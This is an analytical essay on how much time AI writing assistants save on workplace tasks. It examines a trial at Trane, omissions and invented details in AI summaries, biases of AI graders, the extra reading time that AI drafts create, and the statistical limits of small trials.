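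Doctors who tried an earlier tool also noticed more omissions than false statements. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patients' notes. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. One summary left out that a patient was being considered for a kidney transplant. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could process only a few notes at a time, which caused some of the gaps. The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true number may be higher.

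Some AI summaries contain invented details that a reader would have no reason to doubt. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three products that turn a medical consultation into a written note. Two of them described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. In a strict review, AI models confirmed at least one error in 31% of the 565 notes, and clinicians who checked a sample of these errors agreed that nearly all were real.

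That percentage depends heavily on the definition of an error. Fox and colleagues had the same model review a sample of 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9% of them under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies test similar tools.

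In other tests, AI rarely made up information. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about research papers without inventing or distorting anything, but they left some information out.

AI summaries can contain mistakes and still be as good as the ones they replace, because people make mistakes in summaries too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of simulated patient records and 12 in summaries by other clinicians. A worker who summarises an article in four minutes will also miss things.

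Good human summaries still seem better than AI ones. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on documents that included very long texts and scientific papers. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. But raters found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent, so a user who judges summaries by how well they read may trust an AI summary too much.

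### Drafting time and checking time

Time savings on summaries can look very large when researchers count only the time spent drafting. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used AI to summarise 61 laboratory reports for an application to test a new drug in people. The software produced a first draft from 18,870 pages in 3.7 hours. Experienced writers at the drug company Takeda estimated that the same draft would take about 100 hours by hand, which implies a saving of 96%.

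The 3.7 hours don't include correcting the draft. An experienced writer assessed this draft and one for a second application, and found that 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of how the studies worked. All of them left out a mandatory laboratory analysis. Eser and colleagues report no critical errors, although their own definition of a critical error lists omitting this analysis as an example. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

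Writers who work by hand don't read everything either. To read all 18,870 pages in 100 hours, they would have to cover about 189 pages an hour, or one every 19 seconds. A fair comparison would measure how long each method takes to produce a summary that the company could submit.

Software may eventually make checking faster. The program that Lin and colleagues tested lists possible omissions from a summary in less than 20 seconds, for at most 13 cents. A clinician could go through that list instead of rereading the whole record, but would have to reject many of the suggestions and could still miss anything the program didn't flag.

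Karkehabadi and colleagues tested a method for checking whether a summary includes a particular fact. Given one summary with the fact and one without it, the method identified the incomplete one 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it partly reacted to changes in wording that didn't affect the meaning, and its success rate fell to about 60% after the researchers adjusted for this. A user would also have to specify the fact in advance.

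### Copying from the article

The paste block may have slowed the control group on the summary, since many people copy phrases from the source when they summarise on a computer. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, recorded the keystrokes of online workers who condensed medical abstracts to about 100 words. A classifier judged 31 of the 46 summaries to be human-written, and the writers of 26 of those had pasted something. The workers often copied difficult phrases or the whole abstract. Some of the pasted text may have been AI output that the classifier missed.

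In their larger study later that year, Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much of the abstract's wording appeared in the summaries of people who had copied text. About 29% of the summaries classified as human-written took at least a fifth of their text from the abstract, compared with 9% of those classified as AI-written.

Neither study reports how much time copying saved, so its effect at Trane is uncertain. Typing 41 words takes about a minute at 40 words per minute. If pasting had saved the control group that minute, their median would have been about 187 seconds, and AI would still have cut the time by 59%.

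Copying sentences from the article can also save people the effort of finding their own words. Someone who read the article in 81 seconds and spent 20 more pasting in two of its sentences would finish in 101 seconds. The AI group's median time was only 24% lower. Probably few Trane employees would have done this, since they had less reason to hurry than online workers who earn a fixed amount per summary.

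The paste block can't explain the large savings in other trials. Cambon and colleagues gave everyone the meeting transcript and mention no restriction on copying, but Copilot users were still much faster.

### Instructions anyone could check

The request to explain how to address a letter was eight words long, and participants could paste it into the assistant unchanged. They didn't need to add any facts, because the answer is common knowledge and doesn't depend on who is asking.

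Checking the answer was easy too. Most adults know where the address, the return address and the stamp go, so they can spot a mistake without looking anything up. That may be why most participants skimmed the assistant's answer or didn't read it at all.

The saving on the instructions was smaller than on the summary because people could write the instructions fairly quickly without AI. The control group's median answer had only 55 words. If the control group had taken as long on the instructions as on the summary, the AI group's 72 seconds would have been a saving of 71% instead of 46%.

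Many instructions at work are harder to delegate to AI. To explain how a colleague should correct an invoice in the company's own software, the writer would have to describe the software in the prompt and then check every step. The 46% saving applies to instructions that the model can write without such a description and the user can check from memory.

### An outline of a trip the assistant knew nothing about

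The request for the outline was also short, but it didn't contain the facts about the participant's last trip. Participants could type in the main events, accept an invented trip, or write the outline without the assistant. Freeman and colleagues don't report how many people did each.

Typing the events into a prompt would have taken up much of the time saved. The control group's median outline had only 36 words, the fewest of any task, so a prompt that listed five events in four words each would be more than half as long. The AI group's median outline had 213 words. The assistant could add headings and full sentences, but it couldn't add true details about the trip that weren't in the prompt.

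The spread of times is consistent with people having handled the problem in different ways. The fastest quarter of the AI group finished the outline within 29 seconds, about as quickly as the fastest quarter finished the instructions. That is enough time to paste in the request and accept the result, but hardly enough to describe a trip. The slowest quarter took more than 419 seconds on the outline, compared with more than 128 on the instructions. Those who were slowest on the outline may have typed in the facts, corrected a false draft or written it without AI.

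Other explanations are possible, since each quarter had only about eight people. Chance could also account for some of the gap between the 25% saving on the outline and the 46% saving on the instructions, because the outline result wasn't statistically significant. Reading the outlines might not show which explanation is right, because a made-up weekend in Chicago can look much like a real one.

The traveller can easily spot a false event but needs time to replace it. Participants in the experiment faced no consequences for accepting an invented trip, while at work they would have had to give the presentation.

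### Features that affect the saving

The table compares the four tasks. The amount of text replaced is the control group's median word count, plus the article for the summary.

| Task | Where the facts are | Prompt | Text replaced | Checking | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Partly in the writer's head | 23-word request, plus the writer's reasons | 81 words written | Moderate: the writer knows the facts, but the draft is long | 3% |
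| Summary | In the article | Request and article, both pasted | 323 words read and 41 written | Slow: requires the article | 69% |
| Instructions | Common knowledge | 8-word request | 55 words written | Quick: from memory | 46% |
| Outline | In the writer's head | 15-word request, plus the events of the trip | 36 words written | False events are easy to spot but slow to replace | 25% |

If skipping the source explains much of the saving, AI should save more time on longer sources, as long as users don't read them. Results from other trials support this only weakly. The saving was 70% for a summary of two reports at the UK Department for Business and Trade and about 74% for the missed meeting, only slightly more than for Trane's much shorter article. The tools and participants differed, and none of these trials randomly varied source length.

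AI should save less time when users have to make sure the result is correct. Central bank staff in Ireland saved 34% when they answered questions about a financial report, and people in Haslberger and colleagues' trial saved 22% on questions about a complex text. Both savings are well below those for open-ended summaries. But answering several questions may also take more prompts, so these results don't isolate the effect of checking. Researchers could isolate it by requiring a random half of an AI group to read the source before submitting a summary.

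The explanation for the outline is also untested. Researchers could test it by giving everyone notes on the same trip and letting only some people paste the notes into the assistant. An assistant with access to a user's calendar and travel bookings could find many of the events itself. If missing facts are the main obstacle, people with such an assistant should finish the outline about as quickly as the instructions, which would raise the saving from 25% to roughly 50%.

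## Is the faster text as good?

The Trane team had an AI model grade the answers, and the AI group scored slightly higher than the control group. But the grades mostly measured spelling and grammar, and the AI group's median email was more than four times as long. At an average reading speed, the recipient needs about 70 more seconds to read the longer email, while the writer saved 7 seconds. In a Microsoft study, however, raters found AI rewrites of business emails clearer and more concise than the originals.

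### Speed and errors

Anyone can finish sooner by doing worse work, so a time saving means little unless researchers also measure quality or hold it constant. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skips the check and finishes in 6. Their time savings are 62% and 93%, but the second brief still contains both errors, and someone will have to deal with them later.

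In the Harvard trial with management consultants, the researchers gave some participants a task they had chosen because the model handled it badly. Lijo notes that consultants with AI were faster on this task too, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without it.

Lijo recommends reporting the time saved together with the change in the share of finished texts that contain an error. If AI lets more errors through, the two numbers give a break-even cost:

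break-even cost of an error = time saved per text / additional errors per text

The Trane trial didn't count errors, but suppose AI had added one error per hundred emails. With 7 seconds saved per email, the tool would save time overall only if each error took less than 700 seconds, or about 12 minutes, to sort out. For the summary, where the saving was 171 seconds, the limit at the same error rate would be almost five hours.

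Quality can improve along with speed, as Noy and Zhang found. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) describes a trial in which native Japanese speakers caught up on a meeting held in English. With Copilot they answered 97.5% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 83.8% without. They also wrote their summaries 21% faster with Copilot, although Edelman doesn't mark that difference as statistically significant.

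Some researchers adjust the times for quality. In Microsoft's common-task study, Copilot users wrote content 63% faster, or 58% faster with quality held constant. This adjustment compares people whose texts scored alike, but those people may differ in skill. The comparison therefore loses some of the protection of random assignment. It also depends on the quality score, which here came from an AI grader.

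### Human graders, checklists and AI graders

Noy and Zhang's graders were professionals who didn't know which texts involved AI. Such graders can judge whether a text would work in their field, but they are expensive and don't always agree.

Cambon and colleagues scored the missed-meeting emails against a checklist of facts, which leaves less to opinion. But this kind of count doesn't penalise invented details, and a rude or confusing email can still get full marks.

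AI graders are cheap enough to score every text on both facts and style. Edelman and colleagues had an OpenAI model judge, for example, whether a text mentioned a particular deadline, how well written it was and whether it suited a customer. On the blog post about the gaming laptop, Copilot users scored 5.4% higher for quality and 4.5% lower for facts. Only the quality difference was statistically significant, but a single overall grade would have hidden the possible trade-off.

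### The grades at Trane

Freeman and colleagues used GPT-4 as their grader. For each answer, they gave it the task, the participant's text and a three-point scale:

- **1:** the response doesn't answer the question.
- **2:** it answers the question, with spelling and grammar errors.
- **3:** it answers the question in good English.

The researchers set the model's randomness to zero, had it grade every answer three times, and used the average, expressed as a whole number. They report that most grades were close together and that more of the lower ones were in the control group.

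GPT-4 also identified incomplete answers, which the team removed. If these were the answers with a grade of 1, the remaining grades, 2 and 3, differed only in language errors. People typing into a web form often misspell words, which chatbots rarely do, so the AI group would probably have scored higher even if its texts were no more useful.

The scale has no grade for false statements, the wrong tone or excessive length. A well-written outline of a trip that never happened gets a 3, and so does a fluent summary that dates a technique to the wrong decade. An employee who gives three convincing reasons for attending the conference but misspells two words gets a 2.

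Grading each answer three times doesn't solve this. Repetition reduces random variation, but there is already little of it when the randomness setting is zero. A grader that isn't told to look for invented facts will probably ignore them all three times.

### Do AI graders agree with people?

Microsoft found a correlation of about 0.68 between its AI grades and human grades, so the AI grades account for a little under half of the variation in the human ones (0.68² ≈ 0.46). The correlation between two of Noy and Zhang's human graders was lower, at 0.44, but the tasks differed, and it is easier to agree on whether a text mentions a deadline than on whether a press release is good.

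A correlation also can't rule out favouritism. If a grader gave every AI text an extra half point, its grades could still correlate well with human ones, but the comparison between the AI group and the control group would be wrong. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), for example, an AI grader's ranking of answers to one set of questions had a correlation of 0.49 with the human ranking, both for GPT-4o's answers and for those of another model, Sonnet. The grader's average mark for Sonnet was almost the same as the human average, but its average for GPT-4o was 1.14 points higher than the human average on a five-point scale.

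Many AI graders prefer longer texts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four models choose between the summaries. When a grader picked a winner, it chose the longer summary 74% of the time, although the winner and loser differed by only about 14 words on average. After the researchers made all the summaries nearly the same length, the share fell to 57%. Swapping the order of the two summaries also reversed the choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the layout of the prompt.

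The preference for longer text doesn't appear in every study. In the polymer study, grades barely rose with length (the correlation was at most 0.15), and answers with the top grade were shorter than those one grade below.

AI graders may also favour AI text over human text. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked nine small models to choose between human and AI summaries of about 100 words each. The models rarely chose the human-written summary. But Fang and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the same pairs, and some of the AI summaries may have been better.

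Workplace emails show a similar gap. For *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players write emails as a human resources officer, such as one refusing a new employee a private office. GPT-4o judged whether each email achieved its goal. It passed 23.5% of the human emails, and 48% and 54% of those by the two best models. AI emails were longer, but GPT-4o still mostly preferred them after the researchers controlled for length. GPT-4o passed only 22% of its own emails, so it didn't favour its own writing.

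Freeman and colleagues argued that GPT-4 could grade GPT-3.5's text objectively because the two models differ enough in their training. Their argument addresses the risk that a model prefers its own writing, a preference Zarei and colleagues didn't find overall, but not the risk that it prefers AI text in general. It is unknown how much either bias affected the Trane grades, because GPT-4 graded each answer separately and had a narrow question to answer.

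The choice of grader can change how people write. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people writing captions took 85 seconds and wrote 251 characters on average when ChatGPT would grade them, compared with 94 seconds and 229 characters when a human would. Changing only the grader made a 10% difference in time, three times the saving on the Trane email.

### The reader's time

The Trane answers differed far more in length than in grades. The table compares the time the writer saved with the extra reading time, assuming Brysbaert's average of 238 words per minute.

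| Task | Median words without pasting | Median words with pasting | Rise | Additional reading time | Writer's time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 81 | 355 | 338% | 69 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Summary | 41 | 66 | 61% | 6 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Instructions | 55 | 276 | 402% | 56 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Outline | 36 | 213 | 492% | 45 seconds | 35 seconds |

The paper's "Increase" figures are higher, such as 438% for the email, because they give the longer text's length as a percentage of the shorter's. An email 4.38 times as long is 338% longer.

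With one reader, the AI email adds about a minute more reading time than it saves in writing time. A recipient who skims at twice the average speed still spends an extra 35 seconds reading it. The 7 seconds the writer saves would offset the extra reading only if the AI email were at most 28 words longer than the one written without AI.

The time saved also depends on the number of readers. If one colleague reads each of the four texts, AI still saves 98 seconds in total, thanks to the summary. With two readers each, it adds 77 seconds. These sums treat the medians as typical texts and assume that colleagues read everything. In practice they often don't, and an outline written only for the writer's own use has no other reader.

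Most of an AI draft's length probably reaches the recipient. In the experiment reported in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), people given AI drafts kept most of the text.

Writers can ask for a shorter draft, but models often miss the requested length. When Zarei and colleagues asked for a specific word count, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of it, depending on the model. Still, even a draft that runs a third over an 80-word target is much shorter than 355 words.

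### When more words are worth reading

The extra reading time is wasted only if the extra words are useless. A new employee may need all 276 words of a set of instructions, and 56 seconds of reading is worthwhile if it prevents a mistake or a follow-up question. An experienced colleague who only wants to know where the stamp goes gains nothing from the extra detail. A manager deciding on a conference request needs the cost, the dates and the reasons, so a longer email is better only if it adds such facts.

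Without new facts, AI mostly moves work from the writer to the reader, who has to find the point of the message. Lijo calls this "moved time". *Queue & AI* (2026), which models how work passes through an organisation, similarly argues that if AI shifts the correction of errors to a later stage, adding up the time saved on individual tasks will overstate what the organisation gains.

### Low-quality AI text between colleagues

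The best-known evidence on this drawback comes from a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort out the problems. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025.

According to Fortune (2025), 40% of respondents had received workslop in the past month and spent almost two hours on each item. The researchers used respondents' salaries to estimate that workslop costs $186 a month per affected worker, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

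Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) report in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* that 53% of respondents also admit to sending such work at least some of the time. Axios reports that 18% of people who use AI at work admit to it, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the researchers worded the question or grouped the answers.

All these figures depend on people's memory and on their guesses about whether a person or AI wrote a text. People are poor at estimating such times. In Microsoft's common-task study, Copilot users thought the tool had saved them 36 minutes, three times the measured 12. The figures also don't show how long the same people spent on bad memos before AI, so it isn't clear how much of the lost time is new.

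Fewer studies measure what recipients do, and their results are less alarming. In *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), 121 employees at six companies sent 16,880 work emails, some of them rewritten by GPT-5. Rewriting had no direct effect on how many recipients opened or answered the emails, or on how quickly they replied. But the experiment tested changes of tone in emails that people had already written, and it didn't record how long recipients spent reading.

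Telemetry could fill that gap but hasn't yet. The randomised trial in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* tracked time spent on email but not the content of the emails. The median worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it, so few participants would have received many Copilot emails from their team. *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (Small, 2026) describes telemetry from 164,000 workers in which time spent on email and chat more than doubled after people started using AI. Longer messages could have contributed, but so could a busier period or a new role that led people to try AI.

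### Emails that readers preferred

Microsoft's email-rating study is the main evidence that AI can make emails easier to read. The researchers chose emails by five employees with distinctive writing styles from the public archive of Enron, a defunct American energy company. Copilot rewrote the emails in each author's style, and 62 native speakers of American English rated the originals and the rewrites. Cambon and colleagues report that the raters scored the rewrites 18% higher for clarity and 19% higher for conciseness. When asked which version they would rather receive, the raters chose the rewrite 1.75 times as often as the original, or about 64% of the time.

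In a second round with 65 raters, Copilot's neutral emails beat the human ones on both clarity and conciseness, by a wider margin than its imitations of the author's style did.

Another study, from the University of Florida, found that almost 900 professionals considered AI-generated business messages professional, effective and direct, as Alsup (2024) reports.

The Microsoft raters weren't the real recipients, so they couldn't tell whether a rewrite had dropped something the recipient needed. They also weren't told how the texts were written. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study with 261 participants, found that readers considered writers less trustworthy, competent and likeable after learning that AI had been involved, especially in personal messages. An email that wins a blind comparison may do worse with a colleague who recognises the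 AI style.

The Enron result is compatible with the Trane word counts because the two tools had different jobs. Copilot started from a finished email that already contained the facts, while the Trane assistant wrote one from a 23-word request and whatever the writer added. Nguyen and colleagues also found that AI rewrites of human emails often passed more scenarios than emails by either people or AI alone, at least when GPT-4o graded them. But someone who writes an email before having AI improve it still does all the typing, so this approach is more likely to save the reader's time than the writer's.

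## How much can a study of 63 people establish?

The Trane trial gives good evidence that AI saved time on the summary, and more there than on the email. It can't show that AI saves only 3% on email, because the data also fit a true saving of about half the time, or a large slowdown. Freeman and colleagues published medians, quartiles and test results, but no confidence intervals or direct comparison between tasks. Uncredited calculations below are new and use the published figures.

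### From U to a chance

In Trane's rank tests, U counts the pairs of participants, one from each group, in which the control participant took longer. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives a figure that is easier to interpret:

chance that a random control participant took longer than a random AI user = U / (n₁ × n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and "AI user" means anyone in the group that could paste. A result of 50% means neither group tended to be slower. Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, recommends reporting such a figure with the p-value, because the p-value also depends on how many people took part. In one of Peres's examples, the same difference in blood sugar gives a p-value of 0.278 with 10 people per group and 0.014 with 50.

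The tests seem to have left out some of the 63 people, so the table below uses group sizes that fit the published p-values. If AI makes no difference, U should be about half the number of pairs, with a standard deviation of √(n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / 12). Groups of 28 and 31 make 868 pairs, so the expected U is 434, with a standard deviation of 66. The reported U of 426.5 is only 7.5 below that, which gives the reported p-value of 0.915.

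| Task | Group sizes that fit | U | Pairs | Chance that the control participant took longer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 28 and 31 | 426.5 | 868 | 49% | 34% to 64% |
| Summary | 25 and 28 | 626.5 | 700 | 90% | 76% to 96% |
| Instructions | 26 and 30 | 658.5 | 780 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| Outline | 24 and 29 | 453 | 696 | 65% | 49% to 78% |

These intervals are approximate. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) explains that the test's variance formula holds only if both groups' times have the same distribution. This assumption is reasonable for the email, where the two groups' quartiles nearly match. The intervals for the other tasks come from a standard approximation that allows the distributions to differ.

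Judging from the outline, one group seems to have lost seven or eight members and the other only two or three. If people who had to type gave up more often, the people left in each group were no longer quite comparable.

### No detectable saving on email

The quartiles give a rough estimate of how much time AI might have saved, which the 49% chance doesn't show. On a logarithmic scale, writing times often roughly follow a bell curve, in which the quartiles are about 1.35 standard deviations apart. For the email, the quartiles of both groups imply a standard deviation of about 1.35 in the natural logarithm of the time.

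With about 30 people per group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35. Converted back to a ratio of times, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 1.93. The typical AI user might therefore have needed anywhere from about half as long as the typical control participant to about twice as long.

This imprecision comes from differences between people. If two random groups of this size both wrote the email without AI, one group's typical time would be at least 27% longer than the other's in half of such trials.

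Freeman and colleagues label the email result "Not Significant - Strong", as if a p-value near 1 were strong evidence that the tool made no difference. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) includes this error. The Trane trial had an 80% chance of detecting a saving on the email only if the true saving was about 63% or more, so it found no detectable saving but didn't show that there was none.

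### Quartiles and tests that don't match

The interval for the ratio is also rough because the published quartiles and test results don't fit together well. The mismatch is clearest for the instructions. The fastest quarter of the control group finished within 41 seconds, while the slower half of the AI group needed at least 72. If every control participant is paired with every participant in the AI group, the control participant was faster in at least one pair in eight, and so took longer in at most about 88% of pairs. The test result implies 84%, which allows for almost no other pairs in which the control participant was faster, although the two groups' times overlapped widely.

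The next table shows the chances calculated from the quartiles, assuming the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. It also gives a 95% interval for each time saving, calculated in the same way as for the email. A negative saving means the AI group took longer.

| Task | Chance from the test | Chance implied by the quartiles | Time saving | 95% interval from the quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
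| Email | 49% | 51% | 3% | −93% to 51% |
| Summary | 90% | 76% | 69% | 42% to 83% |
| Instructions | 84% | 63% | 46% | −9% to 73% |
| Outline | 65% | 55% | 25% | −84% to 69% |

One possible explanation is that the quartiles cover all 63 people, while the tests cover only those with complete answers. Someone in the control group who gave up after a few seconds would count as very fast in the quartiles but be missing from the tests. Times that don't follow a bell curve could also explain some of the gap.

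Both the published test and the interval from the quartiles support a time saving on the summary. The saving on the instructions is highly significant in the published test, but the interval from the quartiles just includes zero, so this saving is less certain than its p-value suggests.

The paper's age table repeats the slopes for word count, and it also doesn't match the paper's text. According to the text, times in the control group mostly fall with age, but every slope listed for that group is positive. Freeman and colleagues offer the raw data on request, so other researchers could resolve both problems.

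### Comparing two tasks directly

AI probably helps more with summaries than with emails, but that doesn't follow from a significant result for the summary and a non-significant one for the email. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren’t significant differences* gives the example of two equally good drugs, each tested in a trial with a 50% chance of detecting its benefit. Half the time, only one of them will have a significant result.

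The remedy is to test the difference between the two effects. On the summary, the chance that the control participant took longer was 40 percentage points higher than on the email. That gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is more than four standard errors from zero. The same calculation works for every pair of tasks.

| Tasks compared | Gap in the chance | Standard error | p-value |
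|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and email | 40 points | 9 | below 0.0001 |
| Instructions and email | 35 points | 9 | 0.0002 |
| Summary and outline | 24 points | 9 | 0.006 |
| Instructions and outline | 19 points | 9 | 0.04 |
| Outline and email | 16 points | 11 | 0.14 |
| Summary and instructions | 5 points | 7 | 0.48 |

Making six comparisons raises the likelihood that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. A common correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.008. Only the top three comparisons fall below that. The trial therefore doesn't establish the full ranking of the four tasks, or even that AI saves a larger share of the time on a summary than on instructions, although the medians imply savings of 69% and 46%.

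Comparing the confidence intervals by eye would have been misleading. The interval is 71% to 92% for the instructions and 49% to 78% for the outline. These overlap, yet a direct comparison gives a p-value of 0.04 before correction.

The standard errors are calculated as if different people had done each task, but the same people did all four, and someone who is slow at one is probably slow at the others. Accounting for this usually makes a comparison between tasks more precise, so the true p-values may be lower. If the correlation between people's times on the email and the outline were above roughly 0.4, the p-value for the gap between those two tasks would fall below 0.05 before correction. Checking this would require the raw data.

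The difference between the email and the summary also appears in the quartiles, though less clearly. Comparing the two ratios of times gives a p-value of about 0.02. So the evidence that the two tasks differ is good, but its strength depends on which of the published figures are right.

### Why small trials exaggerate

A small trial can also mislead when its result is statistically significant. If the standard error is large, only a large measured effect can reach significance. If the true effect is modest, much of that measured effect must be due to chance.

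Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, use the term "exaggeration ratio" for the average factor by which statistically significant results overestimate an effect. They illustrate it with a published finding that the most attractive parents in a survey of 2,972 people were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). But most known influences on a baby's sex change the chance of a girl by about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from such a study would overestimate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

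To calculate the ratio, researchers need a plausible true effect from outside the study. For the Trane email, 20% is a reasonable choice, since other email experiments found savings between about 10% and 37%. A true saving of 20% would be 0.63 standard errors from zero, and the trial would have about a 10% chance of detecting it. The measured saving would have to be at least 50% to be statistically significant. Significant results would average about 57%, and about one in 20 of them would show AI slowing people down.

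The Trane team published its 3% result. If it had run the email task many times and published only the significant results, readers would think AI cut the time by more than half. The same problem affects collections of small studies, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results.

The summary result is much less vulnerable. If the true saving on summaries were 50%, a trial of this size would detect it more than half the time, and the significant results would average about 60%. The measured saving of 69% may be somewhat too high, but a trivial true saving is unlikely to have produced an estimate that large by chance alone.

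*Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* shows the effect in real data by comparing small samples of brain recordings with a full dataset. With samples of 30, the average chance of detecting a real difference was about 10%, the same as the chance of detecting a 20% saving on the Trane email. Of the significant differences, 98.6% had effect sizes more than five times those in the full data. The effect size in that study is roughly the square of a difference, so a fivefold exaggeration means the difference appears a little over twice its true size.

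These calculations are only as reliable as the assumed true effect. Gelman and Carlin had recommended the method forcefully, so Lakens (2025) was surprised to read that Gelman wouldn't use it in practice and considers its value mainly rhetorical. For the Trane email, the calculation is most useful as a warning against repeating the same small trial and trusting the result only if it is significant.

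### A p-value of 0.062

Like other researchers, Freeman and colleagues want to count a result that narrowly misses significance, in this case the outline's p-value of 0.062. Researchers often describe such results as a "trend towards significance", meaning that a few more participants would have made them significant.

Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014), in *Trap of trends to statistical significance*, calculated how often a trial's p-value would rise if the researchers added more people. Starting from 0.08, it would rise about 35% of the time with 20% more people and about 23% of the time with twice as many. Starting from 0.05, it would rise 21% of the time with twice as many, so the figure for the Trane outline would be about 22%. By the same method, a new trial of the outline with the same number of people would have slightly less than an even chance of reaching significance on its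 own.

*Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* adds that nobody describes a p-value of 0.04 as a trend towards non-significance, although the logic is the same as calling a value just above 0.05 a trend towards significance.

The outline result still provides some evidence of a saving. Its p-value of 0.062 is only slightly weaker evidence than 0.05, which is itself weak. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that even much larger gaps mean less than people think. Two identical experiments can easily produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, because the underlying estimates would be only 1.1 standard errors apart. The outline data favour a saving but are also compatible with none, so a second trial would be more useful than debating the threshold.

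### Problems that more people wouldn't solve

With 6,300 participants, Trane would have measured the saving very precisely, but only for the one email it used. The same is true of the single article, set of instructions and outline. Savings varied widely across the other email experiments, partly because people had different emails to write.

Suppose the true saving varies from one email to the next with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The estimate from a trial with one email could then differ from the average for all emails by up to about 29 points in either direction, with 95% confidence, however many people took part. Using four emails would reduce the margin to about 15 points, and using sixteen would reduce it to about 7. The claim that AI saves less on emails than on summaries has the same weakness, because the trial compared only one email with one summary.

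Many participants were at a data conference and the rest volunteered. Recruiting more people in the same way would give a more precise estimate for people who are interested in data and willing to test an AI tool, but it wouldn't make the sample more typical.

Participants also had little at stake. Freeman and colleagues mention no payment for good work, and nobody had to send the email or give the presentation. People in that position may accept a draft that they would correct at work, which would overstate the time saved. A bonus doesn't fully solve this. Noy and Zhang note that their bonuses encouraged people to write good generic text quickly, while office workers want to be promoted and keep their jobs. That may lead them to put in visible effort or develop a personal style, and ChatGPT is less useful for both.

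All participants knew whether they could use the assistant. Some people in the AI group may have hurried because they expected the tool to make them fast, and people who found pasting blocked may have lost interest. Researchers can't hide a chatbot from the person using it, and hiding which model it uses helps only with comparisons between models. They can, however, keep the staff who run the sessions from knowing each participant's group. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that effects can be inflated when experimenters know what result to expect, and the Trane paper doesn't mention whether the monitors knew who was in which group.

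Finally, Trane was evaluating its own tool. An employer that has just given a tool to 40,000 people has reasons to prefer a good result, and the analysis involved many choices, such as which answers to remove, which times to treat as extreme and how to interpret a p-value of 0.062. The paper mentions no plan for making these choices that was registered in advance. There is no sign that the team hid bad news, since the paper's summary includes the near-zero saving on email.

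### A better trial

A better trial would include several examples of each task, such as four emails that differ in length and in how many facts the writer has to supply. Participants would open the tools they needed before starting, then do the examples in a random order, and both groups would be able to paste.

Everyone would first write one email without AI, as in Noy and Zhang's trial, so the researchers could adjust for differences in writing speed. Even with 453 people, Noy and Zhang's groups differed noticeably on two of 13 characteristics, about as many as chance would produce. In the AI group, 96% had a job and 11% worked in human resources, compared with 91% and 6% of the control group.

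The assistant would record every prompt, answer and pause. The researchers could then see who used it and how long people spent prompting, waiting and checking, instead of inferring this from the total time. They would also report how many people dropped out of each group. Graders would check the texts for errors without knowing which group wrote them.

The number of participants depends on the smallest saving worth detecting. For a saving of 20%, an 80% chance of detecting it and a threshold of 0.05, the formula is:

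people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation of the log times)² / (ln 0.8)²

Noy and Zhang's results give an estimate of the spread for longer writing. Their 11-minute saving equalled 0.75 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 15 minutes. The control group averaged 27 minutes, which makes the spread about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The spread for the Trane email is much larger, at 1.35, and the number of people a study needs grows with the square of the spread.

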